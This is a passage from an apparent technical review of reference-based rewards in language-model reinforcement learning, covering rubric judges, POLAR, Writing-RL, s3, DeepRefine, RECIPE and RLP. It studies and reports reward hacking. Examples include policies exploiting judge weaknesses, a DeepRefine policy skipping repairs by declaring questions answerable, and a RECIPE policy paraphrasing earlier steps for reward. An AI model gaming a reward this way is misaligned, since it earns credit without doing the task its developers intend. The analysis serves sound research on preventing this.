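| Judge has a rubric written without the reference | 32.0% |
| Judge has a rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Judge has a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The paper's weakest rubrics scored 32.0% and direct use of the reference scored 31.7%, a gap too small to support the paper's claim that even these rubrics did significantly better. Rubrics written from the reference have a clearer lead over direct use.

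A rubric can still turn the details of one answer into requirements. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient in the first four hours. The reference recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric lists that dose as essential. An answer that made a good case for a different dose would lose those points, even if its dose were the correct one.

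Dou and colleagues explicitly reward resemblance to the reference. Given a prompt, a reference and a new answer, their reward model, POLAR, scores the answer higher the closer it is to the reference. They pre-trained POLAR to tell whether two texts came from the same language model, using output from 184 models and checkpoints. People then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst.

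They trained InternLM3-8B with POLAR and with simpler reward models, and measured the average score over 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Reads only the answer | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Also reads a reference | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Also reads a reference, with pre-training | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Adding a reference was worth 1 to 2 points, and pre-training was worth another 2 to 3.

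A policy can learn from a reference answer without copying its words, because POLAR can give a high score to an answer written differently. When Dou and colleagues trained three policies with POLAR's scores, the policies' averages rose by 6.7, 6.0 and 6.0 points. Training them to imitate the same references directly changed the averages by −0.1, −0.3 and +1.3 points.

In every human ranking that POLAR was trained on, the reference was the best of the three answers. POLAR therefore had no examples of a new answer that was better than the reference, and its pre-training taught it to give lower scores to answers from a different model than the one that wrote the reference. This matters little while the references are much better than the policy's answers. As the policy catches up, R2-Write's judge can still reward an answer for being better than the reference, while POLAR may pull the policy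 back towards it.

### Raising the bar during training

A developer can replace a reference that has become too easy to beat. *Writing-RL* (2025) does this separately for each writing prompt. Before training, the developers collect several answers to the prompt, have a language model score them, and sort them from worst to best. The policy first competes against a weak answer, and when it wins, the next better answer becomes the reference. Different prompts can be at different levels, which avoids the misleading average described above. The schedule needs no extra sampling during training, because the algorithm already computes which answers won.

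Starting with easy references makes sense because in PIT, training on the harder ones alone brought almost no improvement. There is less evidence that moving the reference helps more than keeping a well-chosen one fixed. In R2-Write's comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Writing-RL scored 78.2 on WritingBench, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained against fixed references scored 78.4. The two models also differed in other parts of their training, so their scores don't isolate the effect of moving the reference.

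If one win among eight responses were enough to move up to a harder reference, a policy with only a 5% chance of winning with each response would move up 34% of the time. Requiring a win rate of, say, 70% over several groups would be safer but slower.

Using the policy's own highest-scoring answer so far takes fewer resources than other ways of getting a harder reference, but it favors answers that the judge scored too high. Suppose 100 answers are equally good and the judge's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 2.5 points too high on average, so a new answer that is really 1 point better will usually score lower. If the judge has a weakness, the chosen answer will probably exploit it. A second, independent judge could rescore that answer before it becomes the reference.

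Developers can also keep the policy's win rate near 50% by using a recent copy of the policy as the opponent, as in self-play, but the copy will probably share any trick the policy has learned.

Changing the reference also makes the training curve harder to read. A win rate that stays at 50% could mean that the policy is improving as fast as its references or that neither is improving. The developers need to test the policy against something fixed to tell which is happening.

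### Rewarding what the model added

When the policy is one part of a larger system, the natural reference is what the system would produce without it. *s3* (2025) trains a model to search for documents that help another model answer a question. The reward is the accuracy of the answer with those documents minus the accuracy with documents from an ordinary search on the original question. It is 1 when only the trained model's documents lead to a right answer.

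For any one question, the accuracy of ordinary search is a fixed baseline, so subtracting it doesn't change the goal. In practice, the baseline mainly affects which questions are used for training, since s3 leaves out those that ordinary search already answers. This avoids using samples on questions with little to gain, but it also means the policy is never penalized for getting a question wrong that ordinary search gets right.

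Huang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRefine*, adapted this reward for a model that repairs knowledge bases, collections of facts that other models look things up in. The policy reads the facts related to a question, works out what is missing or wrong, and adds, deletes or renames entries. Another model answers the question before and after the repair, and the reward is the gain in F1, a measure of the overlap in words with the correct answer:

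$$R = \mathrm{F1}_{\text{after}} - \mathrm{F1}_{\text{before}}.$$

They train with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question. According to the published algorithm, the "before" answer comes from a single run at the start, and all 16 attempts share its score. Any fixed reference cancels within a group, so training on the "after" score alone would have produced the same updates. The subtraction does make the curves easier to read, since zero means the repairs changed nothing.

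It also couldn't have stopped the policy from learning, early in training, to declare more questions answerable as they stood, which let it skip the repair and avoid a negative reward. If most repairs did harm at that point, leaving the facts alone would have scored above the group average with either reward. Later in training, the policy went back to longer attempts and better repairs.

With the 8-billion-parameter model, average F1 on five datasets was 31.9 without repairs, 35.5 with repairs by the untrained model and 36.7 with repairs by the trained model. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from the repair procedure itself, and the rest from reinforcement learning. The repairs also raised F1 by 1.5 to 12.9 points on questions that were not used to make them.

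### Progress towards a limit

The same gain can mean different things depending on how much room was left. Seminara, Furnari and Torresani (2026), in *RECIPE*, allow for this in training a model to plan the remaining steps of a task, such as fixing a bicycle tyre. Their reward measures how well a sequence of steps matches the narration of real instructional videos, on a scale up to 1. The steps already taken have a score $A_{\text{before}}$ by themselves, and the whole sequence scores $A_{\text{after}}$ once the policy has added its plan. The relative progress is

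$$\rho = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{1 - A_{\text{before}}}.$$

For a given prompt, this formula only shifts and rescales $A_{\text{after}}$, and GRPO undoes both changes. If Seminara and colleagues had used $\rho$ as the reward, the history score would have had no effect on training, just as in DeepRefine.

They use it to set a threshold instead. A plan with $\rho$ of at least 0.10 earns $A_{\text{after}}$, and any other plan earns $2(\rho - 0.10)$, which is negative and can't go below −1. The table shows the effect on four plans when the history scores 0.60.

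| Score with the plan | Progress | Reward | GRPO advantage from the score alone | GRPO advantage from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.88 | −1.06 |
| 0.63 | 0.075 | −0.05 | −0.56 | −0.93 |
| 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.64 | −0.24 | +0.92 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +1.69 | +1.08 |

The third plan is barely better than the second, but it crosses the threshold, so training now makes it more likely. When all four plans are on the same side of the threshold, the advantages are the same as with the plain score, unless some rewards have reached the lower limit.

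Dividing by the remaining gap makes this threshold easier to reach when the history already scores high. If the history scores 0.90, an absolute gain of 0.10 would require a perfect match, while a relative gain of 0.10 requires only 0.91.

Seminara and colleagues tested each part with a 3-billion-parameter model. A language model graded the plans, and the scores are averages over datasets similar to the training data and over new ones.

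| Reward | Familiar datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.4% | 23.1% |
| Full reward | 39.2% | 39.4% |
| Without the history's score | 33.4% | 30.8% |
| Without dividing by the remaining gap | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| Without the threshold | 35.4% | 34.0% |

Without the history's score as a reference, the policy learned to paraphrase the steps already taken, which match the videos well but add nothing. This is one of the clearest cases of a reference reducing reward hacking. The reference worked because it set the threshold a plan had to pass to earn a positive reward.

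### Reasoning compared with no reasoning

A model's reasoning can also count as its contribution. In *RLP* (2025), the model writes a short chain of thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is

$$\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far, thought}) - \log \bar p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far}),$$

where $\bar p$ comes from a copy of the model that predicts without a thought. If the copy gives the correct token a 20% chance and the thought raises it to 40%, the reward is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A thought that lowers the chance gets a negative reward. No one has to write or check an answer, because the text itself supplies the correct token, so this reward is available at every position in any document.

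RLPR applies a similar idea to questions with known answers. It rewards reasoning for making the correct answer more likely than it was without reasoning, so it doesn't need a program to check what the model wrote. This reward uses two references, the known answer as a target and the model's chance of giving it without reasoning as a baseline. A short, obvious answer may have a 90% chance without any reasoning, and subtracting that chance keeps the model from being rewarded for reasoning that didn't help.

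Subtracting a fixed baseline, the score without reasoning, doesn't change which chain of thought is best, but it shows where reasoning helps enough to be worth doing. If reasoning raises the chance of the correct answer from 90% to 92%, the gain is 2 points, while a rise from 30% to 50% is a gain of 20.

RLP's reference also improves as the model gets better at predicting without a thought, because the copy's parameters are a moving average of the model's own. The model could in principle raise its reward by getting worse at this, as a policy can by weakening its first draft. But RLP updates the parameters only through the tokens of the thought and treats the copy's prediction as a constant when computing the update, so it never directly rewards a weaker prediction. The prediction could get worse only as a side effect of learning to write thoughts.
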